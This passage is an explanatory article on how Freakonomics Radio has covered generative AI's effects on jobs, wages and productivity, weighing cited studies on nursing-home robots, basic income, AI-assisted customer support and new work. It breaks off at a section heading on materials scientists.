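# Freakonomics Radio on generative AI, jobs and productivity since ChatGPT

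## The show, its AI episodes and the economic terms

Freakonomics Radio is a weekly American podcast about economics and everyday behavior, and the flagship of its podcast network. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it has covered several times how generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request) affects jobs, wages and productivity. The host, Stephen J. Dubner, is a journalist who wrote the 2005 bestseller *Freakonomics* with the economist Steven Levitt. Levitt hosted an interview podcast on the same network, *People I (Mostly) Admire*, for five years. In January 2026 he announced its end and began hosting occasional episodes of Freakonomics Radio. A typical episode combines excerpts from recorded interviews with narration read by Dubner, so a figure may come from a guest or from Dubner's script, which is sometimes worded more strongly than the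 study it cites. The show publishes a transcript, followed by a list of the speakers and the studies behind the episode.

Dubner did not host all of the AI episodes. The reporter Adam Davidson, a co-founder of the public-radio program *Planet Money*, took his place for the three-part series that Freakonomics Radio (2023) opened on August 23 of that year. Freakonomics Radio's *What Do People Do All Day?* is about work in general, but its guests include David Autor, an MIT labor economist who also talked to Levitt on the sister show. In early 2026 Freakonomics Radio ran an episode on medical AI and borrowed two on driverless cars from PJ Vogt's podcast *Search Engine*. These are the main episodes on AI and work from 2023 to early May 2026:

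| Date | Episode | Host | Main guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "Satya Nadella's Intelligence Is Not Artificial" | Dubner | Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft |
| August–September 2023 | "How to Think About A.I." (three parts) | Adam Davidson | Ajeya Cotra, AI-risk researcher (part two), and others |
| 2024 | "What's Impacting American Workers?" (*People I (Mostly) Admire*) | Levitt | David Autor |
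| October 3, 2024 | "What Do People Do All Day?" | Dubner | David Autor; James Suzman, anthropologist |
| November 18, 2024 | "How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse" (update) | Dubner | David Autor; Karen Eggleston and Yong Suk Lee, economists; James Rosenman, nursing-home executive |
| September 17, 2025 | "Is the World Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income?" (update) | Dubner | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Evelyn Forget, economists |
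| January 30, 2026 | "Can A.I. Save Your Life?" | Dubner | Bob Wachter and Pierre Elias, physicians |
| February 27, 2026 | "Werner Herzog Isn't Afraid ..." | Dubner | Werner Herzog, filmmaker |
| March 20, 2026 | "Are Human Drivers Finally Obsolete?" | PJ Vogt | Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson, self-driving-car engineers |
| March 25, 2026 | "In a Driverless World, Who Loses and Who Wins?" | PJ Vogt | Carl Richardson, disability advocate; Julia Mejia, Boston city councilor |

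### Tasks, prices and jobs

Economists who study AI usually break a job into tasks and ask which ones AI can help with, rather than whether it can do the whole job. Suppose a bookkeeper splits a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks, and a large language model (the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, trained to predict text) halves the time that three of them take: writing to clients, sorting receipts and summarizing the month. The bookkeeper's exposure, meaning the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, is then 30%. This figure describes what the software could do. It does not mean that 30% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs, and the firm may never buy the software.

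If the firm does buy the software, the bookkeeper still does all ten tasks, three of them faster. Economists call this augmentation. The same work now takes 34 hours, so labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by about 18%. In displacement, the software takes over the three tasks entirely and the firm needs fewer workers to do them. Then 28 hours of human work remain, and output per hour rises by 43%. It cannot rise further until a machine can do some of the other seven tasks. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that automation creates bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that these bottlenecks limit productivity growth.

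You can't tell from either word how many bookkeepers will have work. Suppose a firm employs 100 of them, labor is its only cost, and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving from augmentation. Each set of accounts now needs 15% less labor, so its price falls by 15%. If clients want as many accounts as before, the firm needs only 85 bookkeepers. If the lower price brings in about 18% more work, the firm keeps all 100, and if work grows by more than that, it hires.

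The size of this response is the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. On these assumptions the firm needs 100 × 0.85^(1 − e) bookkeepers, or 92 when e is 0.5, 100 when it is 1, and 118 when it is 2. So augmentation can reduce employment, and a firm can hire more workers even when some of their tasks are displaced. People who argue about whether AI "replaces" or "helps" workers often overlook how demand responds to price.

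Farming shows what happens when demand hardly responds to lower prices. According to the Kellogg School of Management, farmers with one combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day with far less labor. People do not eat many times more corn because it is cheap, so farm employment shrank while farmers' average income rose, and other parts of the economy grew, "not without some pain." Some of that growth was in what economists call new work, meaning kinds of jobs that did not exist in an earlier period. According to Freakonomics Radio, 60% of the jobs Americans do today did not exist in 1940.

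The bookkeeper's 18% gain might also take years to show up in any statistic. At first, the six saved hours may go into checking the software's work for mistakes, while the firm leaves everything else unchanged. Economists call the long delay between the spread of a new technology and a measurable rise in productivity the productivity paradox, after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity figures. Flat figures are therefore only weak evidence that a technology is useless, and they are no evidence that a boom is coming.

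### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Two of the episodes in the table were first made before ChatGPT, one about physical robots and the other about cash. Freakonomics Radio released the robot episode on May 5, 2021, and ran it again in November 2024 with new figures and a report on a follow-up study.

In the Freakonomics Radio episode *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse*, Dubner introduces the worry with a figure from a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo: one industrial robot typically removes as many as six jobs. He then turns to Karen Eggleston of Stanford, who had studied a different kind of robot with Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, the collaborative robot or "cobot," which works alongside people. Theirs is a field study, meaning it looks at real workers in their ordinary jobs.

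The first write-up was a working paper by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*. A journal version by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), *Robots and labor in the service sector*, followed in August 2026. It covers 857 Japanese nursing homes surveyed in 2017, of which 26% used at least one robot. About 15% of the homes had sensors that warn staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Another type, found in 8% of homes, was devices for lifting people, some of which caregivers wear, and 5% had machines that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet.

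Homes with robots employed 18% more care workers, but the comparison is misleading because those homes also had more of the frailest residents and were more likely to have a personnel manager. The economists therefore used subsidies, which pushed some homes toward robots for reasons unrelated to staffing. From 2015, Japan's prefectures could spend central government money on care robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. The prefectures' plans ranged from no robots to more than one per nursing home.

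The calculation first predicts how likely each home was to have a robot, given its prefecture's plan, its own characteristics and the local labor market. One more planned robot per home raised that likelihood by about 43 percentage points. The second step relates staffing to this predicted adoption, which removes the influence of anything else that made a particular manager keen on both robots and hiring. Economists call the subsidy plan an instrumental variable. The method works only if the plans affected staffing solely through robots, which nobody can prove outright. Eggleston and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by showing that labor markets looked similar in prefectures with and without the subsidies, and by controlling for other subsidies meant to help homes find workers.

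Robots raised the number of care workers by 28%, the number of nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%, according to Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026). Managers with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. However, all the extra workers were "nonregular" employees on flexible and often part-time contracts. The survey did not record hours, so the amount of care may have risen by much less than 28%.

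The missing data on hours also matters for pay. The 2021 paper found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. Asked about this by Dubner, Eggleston called the drop modest and pointed out that monitoring robots shorten the long night shifts, so a nurse who earns a little less for fewer hours may be no worse off. That is reasonable, but it is a guess without data on hours. When Dubner suggested the headline that robots and workers had turned out to be best friends, she agreed that it was "a little sunny."

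The estimates have also changed between drafts. In a version that Eggleston and Lee presented at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), robots had little effect on overall staffing and *increased* turnover among regular care workers. The direction of the published result may well be right, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests.

Labor-saving machines probably add staff here by making care jobs easier to fill. Japan's long-stay homes are short of people willing to do the work. The ratio of job openings to applicants in care is about twice the Japanese average, and back pain drives some workers out, so a device that reduces back strain or eases night work probably helps the homes recruit and keep staff. Lower prices can't bring in more customers, as they did in the bookkeeper's case, because the government fixes the price of care and the homes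 are already about 97% full. It would be rash to expect the same gain in staff in a trade with plenty of applicants and no shortage of customers. Eggleston and colleagues say that theory alone can't settle the effect on employment, since it depends on whether the robots' help outweighs the tasks they take over.

The follow-up study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), used repeated surveys of nursing homes and asked which tasks the robots did. Homes that adopted robots again had more workers and kept them longer, and caregivers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks. Staff used physical restraints less, and fewer residents developed pressure ulcers, the sores that come from lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2%. These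 are associations, and the paper's summary describes them as such, but Dubner presents them as effects in his narration, saying that robots "did reduce employee turnover" and improved patient outcomes. He also leaves out a finding that Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston included in a brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

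Lee gave Freakonomics Radio a second example, from a construction company that set out to replace its diggers with robots. Workers with ten or twenty years' experience had become too hard to find, so the company built a machine that let someone with one year's experience do the same work. Lee calls this augmentation, which it is for the novice, but it could be closer to displacement for a veteran whose pay depends on being scarce.

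### Basic income as an answer to job loss

The same episode raises the problem that a basic income is meant to solve. Autor tells Dubner that most people receive their share of what an economy produces by selling their labor, and that if machines make labor plentiful, it is unclear what claim they have left. Many people would be poorer even though the country would be richer. The state could replace the lost claim with a guaranteed basic income, a regular cash payment that does not depend on having a job, and finance it by taxing the extra output. Autor does not propose a basic income in the episode. He worries that people who lose work are miserable, and would rather see everyone work a little less than many not work at all. Dubner replies that they may be miserable because society has made work the main way to meet basic needs.

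Dubner devoted an episode to a guaranteed basic income in April 2016, when a University of Manitoba notice, *Freakonomics* (2016), announced Forget's appearance on it. Metacast's *Is the World Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income?* (2025) dates the update to September 17, 2025. The update keeps the original argument that many jobs do not pay a living wage and that new technologies may eliminate some of them.

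The second half of that argument depends on how much machines will do, and two of the guests were known for opposing views on this. Brynjolfsson predicted in *The Second Machine Age* (2014), which he co-wrote, that computers would transform mental work as steam engines had transformed physical work. Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computing had changed economic life less than electricity or the combustion engine had. If Gordon is right, mass job loss is unlikely, and the case for a basic income has to rest on low pay.

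In January 2016, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced that it would fund research on basic income. He argued that technology would eliminate traditional jobs while creating great wealth. The trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. It enrolled 3,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, whose incomes averaged just under $30,000 a year, according to a summary on the podcast site TubeGraph. Of these, 1,000 received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000, the comparison group, received $50 a month.

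The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the employment results in 2024. People who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be working. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less, or about 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no clear move into better jobs. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport and gave more help to others. Their stress and mental health improved, but the improvement faded after the first year.

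Both sides of the basic-income debate can cite these results, because recipients worked less but most kept working. The trial is a weak test of Altman's original argument because it gave temporary money to people who could still find jobs, in years when American employers were mostly short of staff, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it. For someone who lost a $30,000-a-year job to a machine, $1,000 a month would replace two-fifths of that income.

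## The 2023 episodes: Satya Nadella and "How to Think About A.I."

By 2023 Altman was running OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it for a reported 49% stake. Dubner interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for an episode released on June 21 of that year. Podcast Reports' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks A.I. on Freakonomics* (2023) quotes Nadella telling Dubner that a model is not a product, though it can be part of one. Microsoft's first real attempt at such a product was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Early versions worked poorly until OpenAI's GPT-3 model could write code. Nadella expected Microsoft to add AI to all its products, including the office programs that many people use throughout their working day.

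Nadella had told CNBC in May that a new technology can bring "real displacement" of jobs, according to OnMSFT's *AI could cause 'real displacement' of human jobs, says Satya Nadella* (2023). He also expected AI to create jobs by letting far more people write software, and said the world needs a billion developers. A month later Semuels (2023), in *8 Questions*, an interview for *Time*, quoted him describing AI as a "co-pilot" that removes drudgery and keeps a person at the center. In NPR's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, he called this a design decision and said users should treat whatever the software produces as a first draft.

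A copilot augments workers, but augmentation can still eliminate jobs, as it did for the bookkeepers whose clients wanted no extra work. Nadella also had a commercial reason to prefer the word "copilot," though that doesn't make him wrong. Microsoft sells office software mostly by the number of users, so its existing business does best if AI helps workers without replacing them. Four weeks after the episode, it priced its office copilot at $30 per user per month, or $36,000 a year for a firm with 100 users. If the software let the firm cut to 85 users, Microsoft would collect $30,600, and less for its other programs too.

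According to MIT's *Freakonomics Radio Features Power and Progress*, Dubner used questions from a *New York Times* op-ed by two critics of that business, the economist Simon Johnson and Acemoglu, whose robot estimate opened the nursing-home episode. They argued that a few companies, including Microsoft, were gaining too much control over AI. Dubner also mentioned their book *Power and Progress*, which argues that new technology makes most people better off only when somebody steers it toward making workers more useful. On that view, Microsoft's choice of what to build matters a great deal, and a promise that the human stays in control is not enough.

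Nadella's favorite uses of ChatGPT were personal. He told Dubner that he had tried and failed many times to read the philosopher Martin Heidegger and now asked a chatbot for summaries. He also had it translate the Persian poet Rumi, and said it captured the depth of the poetry. Pastis (2023), in *Satya Nadella bet $13 billion that OpenAI will change business*, objected that chatbots still made things up, which a reader without Persian could not easily detect. The Rumi example is ambiguous evidence about jobs. Nadella would probably never have hired a translator, so no translator lost work, but a publisher could use the same software instead of hiring one.

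The figure of a billion developers is easier to check, at least roughly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, counted 100 million developers on its site in January 2023 and more than 180 million in October 2025. These counts include students, hobbyists and people who rarely log in, so they are a poor measure of how many people write software for a living.

### Jokes and writers' rooms

Davidson's series began two months later. In Shore Fire Media's *Adam Davidson Explains A.I. in Three-Part Freakonomics Radio Series* (2023), he says his main finding after months of interviews was that nobody knew where AI was heading, which was why predictions varied so wildly. The first part, "Can A.I. Take a Joke?", tests claims about AI by examining its sense of humor. Comedy is a sensible place to look for creativity because a large language model learns to produce likely continuations, while a joke usually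 needs one the audience did not expect.

Some later evidence suggests that AI can write short jokes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn the Nuances of Human Humor?* describes a test in which 200 readers rated AI-written headlines as comparable to a humor magazine's own. It also describes Witscript, a program whose creator, Joe Toplyn, broke joke writing into a handful of steps, much as the economists split a job into tasks. The program follows these steps, using a language model, to reply to a topic sentence. The headline test covered only single lines, so it does not show that a machine could keep a character funny for six seasons.

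Michael Schur, who created the TV comedy *The Good Place*, talked to Davidson about how AI would change writers' rooms, where a show's writers plan its episodes. Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike since May 2, 2023, partly over AI, and Schur sat on the negotiating committee of their union, the Writers Guild of America. Levitt discussed the same strike on his own show with David Simon, the creator of *The Wire*, who talked about AI's effect on television in Freakonomics Radio's *David Simon Is On Strike. Here's Why*.

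The producers wanted to keep the option of using AI in writing. Defector's *The Computers Are Coming For The Wrong Jobs* described this as funny, partly because AI looked cheap only while investors paid much of its cost. That was little reassurance for writers, since computing tends to get cheaper and a studio could save money even with a bad machine-made script. Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one. If a studio could generate a bad first draft and hire a writer to fix it, the writer might do nearly all the work for the lower fee.

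The strike lasted 148 days, and Scriptnotes (2023), a podcast about screenwriting, reported in October that the writers had ratified a new contract. Under the contract, AI output does not count as literary material or source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

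So the screenwriters got something close to what Acemoglu and Johnson wanted, a say in how employers use the technology. But they had unusual advantages, because one union covered nearly the whole trade and could stop production. A freelance copywriter has no such power. The contract also does not require a studio to make as many shows as before.

### The argument from history

Part two, "New Technologies Always Scare Us. Is A.I. Any Different?", discusses what would happen to people's jobs if AI reached human level. It also covers the history of automation, which many economists find reassuring.

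Their argument starts from a record of false alarms. The economist Daniel Susskind (2025) tells the story of the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that people have repeatedly feared a shortage of work since then. They have been wrong each time. That record could be luck, so supporting the argument also requires a mechanism, which the economist Ryan Bourne sketches in the Cato Institute's *AI*. A machine makes workers more productive, which raises wages, and people spend the extra money on other things. Some of that spending goes to new industries, which hire workers. AI also raises productivity, so it should have the same effect.

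Freakonomics Radio had told a version of this story before Davidson's series, using the piano. Recordings and broadcasts replaced the piano as home entertainment and hurt the piano trade. But more than 200,000 Americans came to work in radio and television broadcasting, another 300,000 in film and sound recording, and nearly 100,000 in repairing electronic equipment. The narrator concedes that a new industry may also have fewer jobs than the old one. The example doesn't show whether the piano makers got any of the new jobs.

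Acemoglu addresses that gap in an interview with Social Science Bites. When power looms took the work of British weavers in the early 19th century, he says, employers did not also introduce technologies that could re-employ them at good wages. He contrasts this with the three decades after the Second World War, when wages grew fast and workers gained new tasks as machines were introduced. If he is right, the pattern in the reassuring story is real but not automatic. A country can automate for decades without creating enough new work, and the recovery may come too late for the workers who were displaced.

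### If AI can do the new jobs too

Ajeya Cotra, a guest in part two, has a more radical reason to doubt the reassuring story. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and was known for a 2020 forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050 until 2022, when she moved it to about 2040. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a good chance that by 2050 the world would be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers, because AI would have automated "all intellectual activity."

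The historical argument assumes that the machine cannot do the work it indirectly creates. Suppose machines eliminate 100 jobs, and the savings pay for 100 jobs' worth of new work. A power loom could weave but could not repair radios or keep accounts, so people did almost all the new work. If AI can do 40% of the new work, only 60 people find jobs. If it can do 95%, only five people do. People still spend their savings on new things, as Bourne describes, but most of the money no longer reaches workers.

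The bookkeeper's ten tasks show where the two sides disagree. If machines take over a share *a* of the work, each hour of human labor produces 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before. With nine of the ten tasks automated, that factor is 10, so a bookkeeper who does only the tenth can serve ten times as many clients. The remaining task is a bottleneck of the kind Benjamin Jones describes, and it can pay very well if those clients exist. Once machines do the tenth task too, no human hours remain and the formula no longer applies. Even extensive partial automation is therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do to wages.

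Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a guest in Davidson's third part, later accepted both parts of this. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said that programmers would become more productive as long as AI left small parts of the job to them. He predicted that AI would eventually take over those parts too, in every industry. Amodei sells the technology, which may be a reason to discount his confidence in it, although warning about lost jobs doesn't obviously help him sell it.

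Even if AI could do everything, people could still find work as long as AI was scarce or expensive, or customers wanted a person, as they may in nursing or live comedy. But no employer will pay someone $40 an hour for work that software does equally well for $2, so wages in such jobs would fall toward the price of the software. Autor raised this problem with Dubner. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers scenarios that include gradual automation and the complete obsolescence of human labor.

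The history of looms and pianos cannot refute Cotra, because it contains no machine that could learn the jobs that replaced the lost ones, but it does give a reason to expect delay. *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), an interview with the economist published on the day the series began, covers how long earlier technologies took to have economy-wide effects and why AI need not cause massive unemployment in the short term. Cotra's phrase "intellectual activity" also leaves out physical work, and automating that would require capable robots as well as software.

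In The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei says the delay may be only a low single-digit number of years, and he worries about whether people can adapt that fast. This is a separate objection from Cotra's. Even if AI eventually created plenty of work for people, a 50-year-old paralegal might need several years to qualify for it and could lose the old job well before then.

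### Founders and prompt engineers

Part three, "A.I. Is Changing Everything. Does That Include You?", is about what people could do with AI in 2023. Amodei argued in the series that nobody would be able to ignore AI for much longer. This has held up well as a prediction about use, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, explained to Davidson how AI could help would-be entrepreneurs. He sets out his reasoning in Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*. Founders have to do many different things, and often fail because they cannot do one or two of them. AI can review a contract, build a website or draft a grant application for someone who cannot afford to hire help. If a start-up's chance of success is the product of how well it does each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, improving the founder's best skill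 from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance by 11%, while improving the worst from 0.2 to 0.6 triples it. On these assumptions, even mediocre legal help can be worth a lot, and it takes no business from lawyers if the founder could never have paid one.

A later experiment tested this idea fairly directly. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp for five months. On average, it made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20%, depending on the draft of the paper, but struggling owners, who should have had the largest gaps to fill, did 8 to 10% worse. Perhaps the struggling owners could not tell good advice from bad, or needed advice on harder problems. Drafting a contract is also a narrower job than advising a whole business, so the result may not contradict Mollick's examples.

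Freakonomics Radio warns in its summary of part three that what makes AI tools helpful also makes them dangerous. Mollick helped to measure one such danger in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published later that September. In it, 758 management consultants did realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. On one task that the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, its users were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. Nadella's advice to treat AI output as a first draft is sound, but evidently hard to follow when the draft is fluent. By July 2025 Mollick was more worried about readiness than about individual mistakes, and told WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the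 wrong way?* (2025) that people were unprepared for everything changing at once.

Anna Bernstein, another guest in part three, was a prompt engineer at Copy.ai, which sold software for writing marketing text. She looked for instructions that made a language model produce what customers wanted. The job had barely existed three years earlier, and in 2023 it looked like a good example of new work. It required a feel for language more than a computing degree, and Anthropic advertised a prompt-engineering job that paid up to $335,000.

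The boom in prompt engineering jobs was short. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that searches for "prompt engineer" on the job site Indeed had risen from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled between 20 and 30. It also cited a Microsoft survey in which the job ranked second to last among new roles companies were considering. Newer models were better at interpreting what users meant and could generate clarifying questions when a prompt was unclear. Companies also trained their existing staff to write prompts, so the skill became part of many jobs and was seldom hired for separately.

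Few people ever held the title, so its decline had little effect on employment. But it is a small example of what Cotra's side expects, because AI created a new kind of work and better AI then took over much of it within about two years.

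## Economists on the show: David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, was a main guest in *What Do People Do All Day?* in October 2024. He measures new work using the US Census Bureau's list of job titles, which may never include "prompt engineer". The claim that 60% of the jobs Americans do today did not exist in 1940 comes from *New Frontiers*, a paper he wrote with Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. Autor dropped out of college and learned to code, as his host recounts in the San Francisco Fed's *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future* (2024), and he took his first economics class at 29.

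### Counting new job titles

People describe their work on the census form in their own words. The Census Bureau sorts the answers using an index of about 30,000 titles, grouped into a few hundred occupations, which it revises roughly every ten years. Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the previous one to find new titles, discarding those that only reworded old ones. The census doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so they estimated the number doing new work mostly from the share of each occupation's titles that were new. For example, if 30 of the 100 titles in an occupation with a million workers are new, about 300,000 people count as doing new work.

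A new title doesn't always mean a new activity, because the bureau adds a title when enough people hold the job, according to MIT News. "Technician, fingernail" dates from 2000, for example, although people had been painting other people's nails long before then. One of the economists, summarizing the paper in Boston University's *New Frontiers* (2024), writes that most current employment is in new "job specialties," which is a weaker but more accurate claim than Dubner's.

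To find out where new work comes from, the economists compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and output. They counted patents that resembled the tasks as automation and patents that resembled the output as augmentation. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with many augmenting patents, while automation slowed their appearance. Changes in what people wanted also led to new titles that had little to do with machines, such as "Tattooers", which entered the index in 1950, and "Conference planners", which entered in 1990.

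Two other findings are less comforting. Until 1980 most new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation has also reduced demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation's positive effect on demand has not grown. This pattern in the American data is close to Acemoglu's account of the power looms.

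Later work by Autor and colleagues, described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative in 2026, found that people in jobs introduced since 1970 earn more than similar people in older jobs. This premium is four times larger when the new job is linked to technology than when it reflects changes in tastes, incomes or demographics. So if AI creates new work, some of it may pay well, though displaced office clerks may not be able to get those jobs.

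The 60% figure also took 78 years to build up, a little under 0.8% of employment a year, or about 4% in five years. If AI displaced 10% of jobs in five years, new work arriving at that pace would replace only about two-fifths of them, and growth in existing kinds of work would have to replace the rest. This arithmetic is crude, because the pace of new work could speed up, but it shows why the 60% figure can't settle the argument about AI.

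### Expert work for people with less training

Autor is nevertheless hopeful about AI. He told WBUR (2024) that earlier technologies hurt the incomes of middle- and working-class Americans and that AI could raise them. He reasons that ordinary computers, which followed explicit rules, took over filing, typing and routine bookkeeping, the tasks that had supported a large middle class of office workers. Computers also gave doctors, lawyers and managers easier access to information, which made their judgment more valuable because it was still scarce.

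AI can supply some of that judgment, so someone with moderate training could do work that now requires an expensive expert. Autor gave nurse practitioners and legal assistants as examples in *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*, an episode of the podcast 3 Takeaways. A nurse practitioner is a nurse with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do in the United States. Autor does not think AI lets just anybody do this work. In a 2024 essay, he compared such tools to a nail gun, which saves a roofer a lot of time but is dangerous in the hands of a hobbyist.

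Nine days after Dubner's episode, Autor was a guest on People I (Mostly) Admire's *What's Impacting American Workers?* (2024), where he and Levitt "spar on A.I.," according to Freakonomics Radio's notes for the episode. The reading list in the notes includes *New Frontiers* and Autor's lecture "Does Automation Replace Experts or Augment Expertise? The Answer Is Yes." The lecture's question poses a problem for his optimism, and he and Neil Thompson later worked through it in their paper *Expertise*.

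When a job combines tasks that need expertise with tasks nearly anyone could do, the effect of automation depends on which tasks it replaces. Automating the easy tasks makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people qualify for it, pay rises and employment falls. If the expert tasks are automated instead, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data. London's cab drivers are an example of the second. They memorize some 25,000 streets, but satellite navigation lets drivers who haven't done so offer nearly the same ride.

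By this logic, a tool that lets nurses do doctors' work raises nurses' pay, lowers doctors' pay and makes care cheaper, which would help the middle class. But the same tool may let a novice do the work of an experienced nurse, which would hurt the experienced nurse. The outcome depends on whose expertise loses value and on whether a trained person is still needed to work with the tool. Autor's argument relies on that need, which would be temporary if Cotra is right about AI taking over all intellectual activity.

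State licensing laws also determine what American nurse practitioners may do without a doctor, and doctors' associations have fought for decades to keep the list short. Capable AI would not change those laws by itself.

### Brynjolfsson and the Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson and London Breed, San Francisco's outgoing mayor, were guests at a live show in the city that Freakonomics released on January 21, 2025. Dubner had interviewed Brynjolfsson about basic income years earlier. This time he asked whether AI can be "human-centered," a phrase from the name of the Stanford institute where Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow.

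Brynjolfsson's answer relies on what he calls the Turing trap, the subject of a 2022 essay and of a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek (Brookings' *The Turing Trap*, 2022). In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this was a bad target for the economy. A machine that imitates a worker well enough can replace that worker, who then has less power to demand a share of what the machine produces. A machine that does things people can't still needs people to work with it, so they keep their bargaining power. The trap is that those who lose economic power may also lose the political power to change course.

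He also argues that imitation is the less ambitious goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, nobody would have had to work, but the Greeks would still have had clay pots and carts, and no vaccines. Most of the gain in living standards since then came from doing new things.

Imitation still appeals to engineers, who find human performance a convenient benchmark, and to managers, who can cut a wage bill more easily than they can invent a product. The United States also encourages it by taxing wages more heavily than equipment. Brynjolfsson would like governments to remove that tax advantage. His proposal is more specific than Nadella's talk of copilots, but it has the same weakness, because a firm with augmented workers may need fewer of them.

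### An AI assistant for customer support

Brynjolfsson's best evidence that AI can help workers is *Generative AI at Work*, which he wrote with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond and first released in April 2023, almost two years before the live show. It is a field study of about 5,200 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered chat questions from small businesses that used an American company's software. The company added an assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, that read the chats in real time, suggested replies and pointed agents to technical documents. The agents were free to ignore it.

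The company gave the tool to different agents at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Suppose one group goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while the waiting group goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The economists would attribute only the extra 0.3, or about 14%, to the tool. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

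The actual average gain was 14% in the early draft and 15% in the version published in 2025. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats the draft's figure. In the draft, the gain for new and low-skilled agents was about a third. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

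The tool had learned from past chats which answers worked, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. When novices followed its suggestions, their messages came to resemble those of skilled colleagues, as *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the literature, also notes. Agents who had used the tool did better than before even when it was down, so they were learning and not just copying. The best agents had supplied the knowledge that made their colleagues more productive, but the company did not pay them extra for it.

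This fits Autor's argument very well, and a newer experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba partly supports it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), researchers gave an AI assistant to randomly selected chat agents, which removes most concerns about differences between the agents who got it and those who didn't. Agents with the assistant identified customers' problems more quickly, finished chats sooner and received better ratings. The researchers add that counting only resolved problems may miss much of the benefit, which suggests that customers' experience improved more than the solutions did.

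Neither study can show what happens to the number of jobs. If agents solve 15% more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs only 87 agents for every 100 it had. Software customers usually don't pay per question, so cheaper support may not bring in many more questions, though a company could decide to improve its service instead of cutting staff. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI was handling so many conversations. This is one executive's account, and his company sells such AI, but a study of agents who keep their jobs would miss cuts like these.

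### The paper on materials scientists

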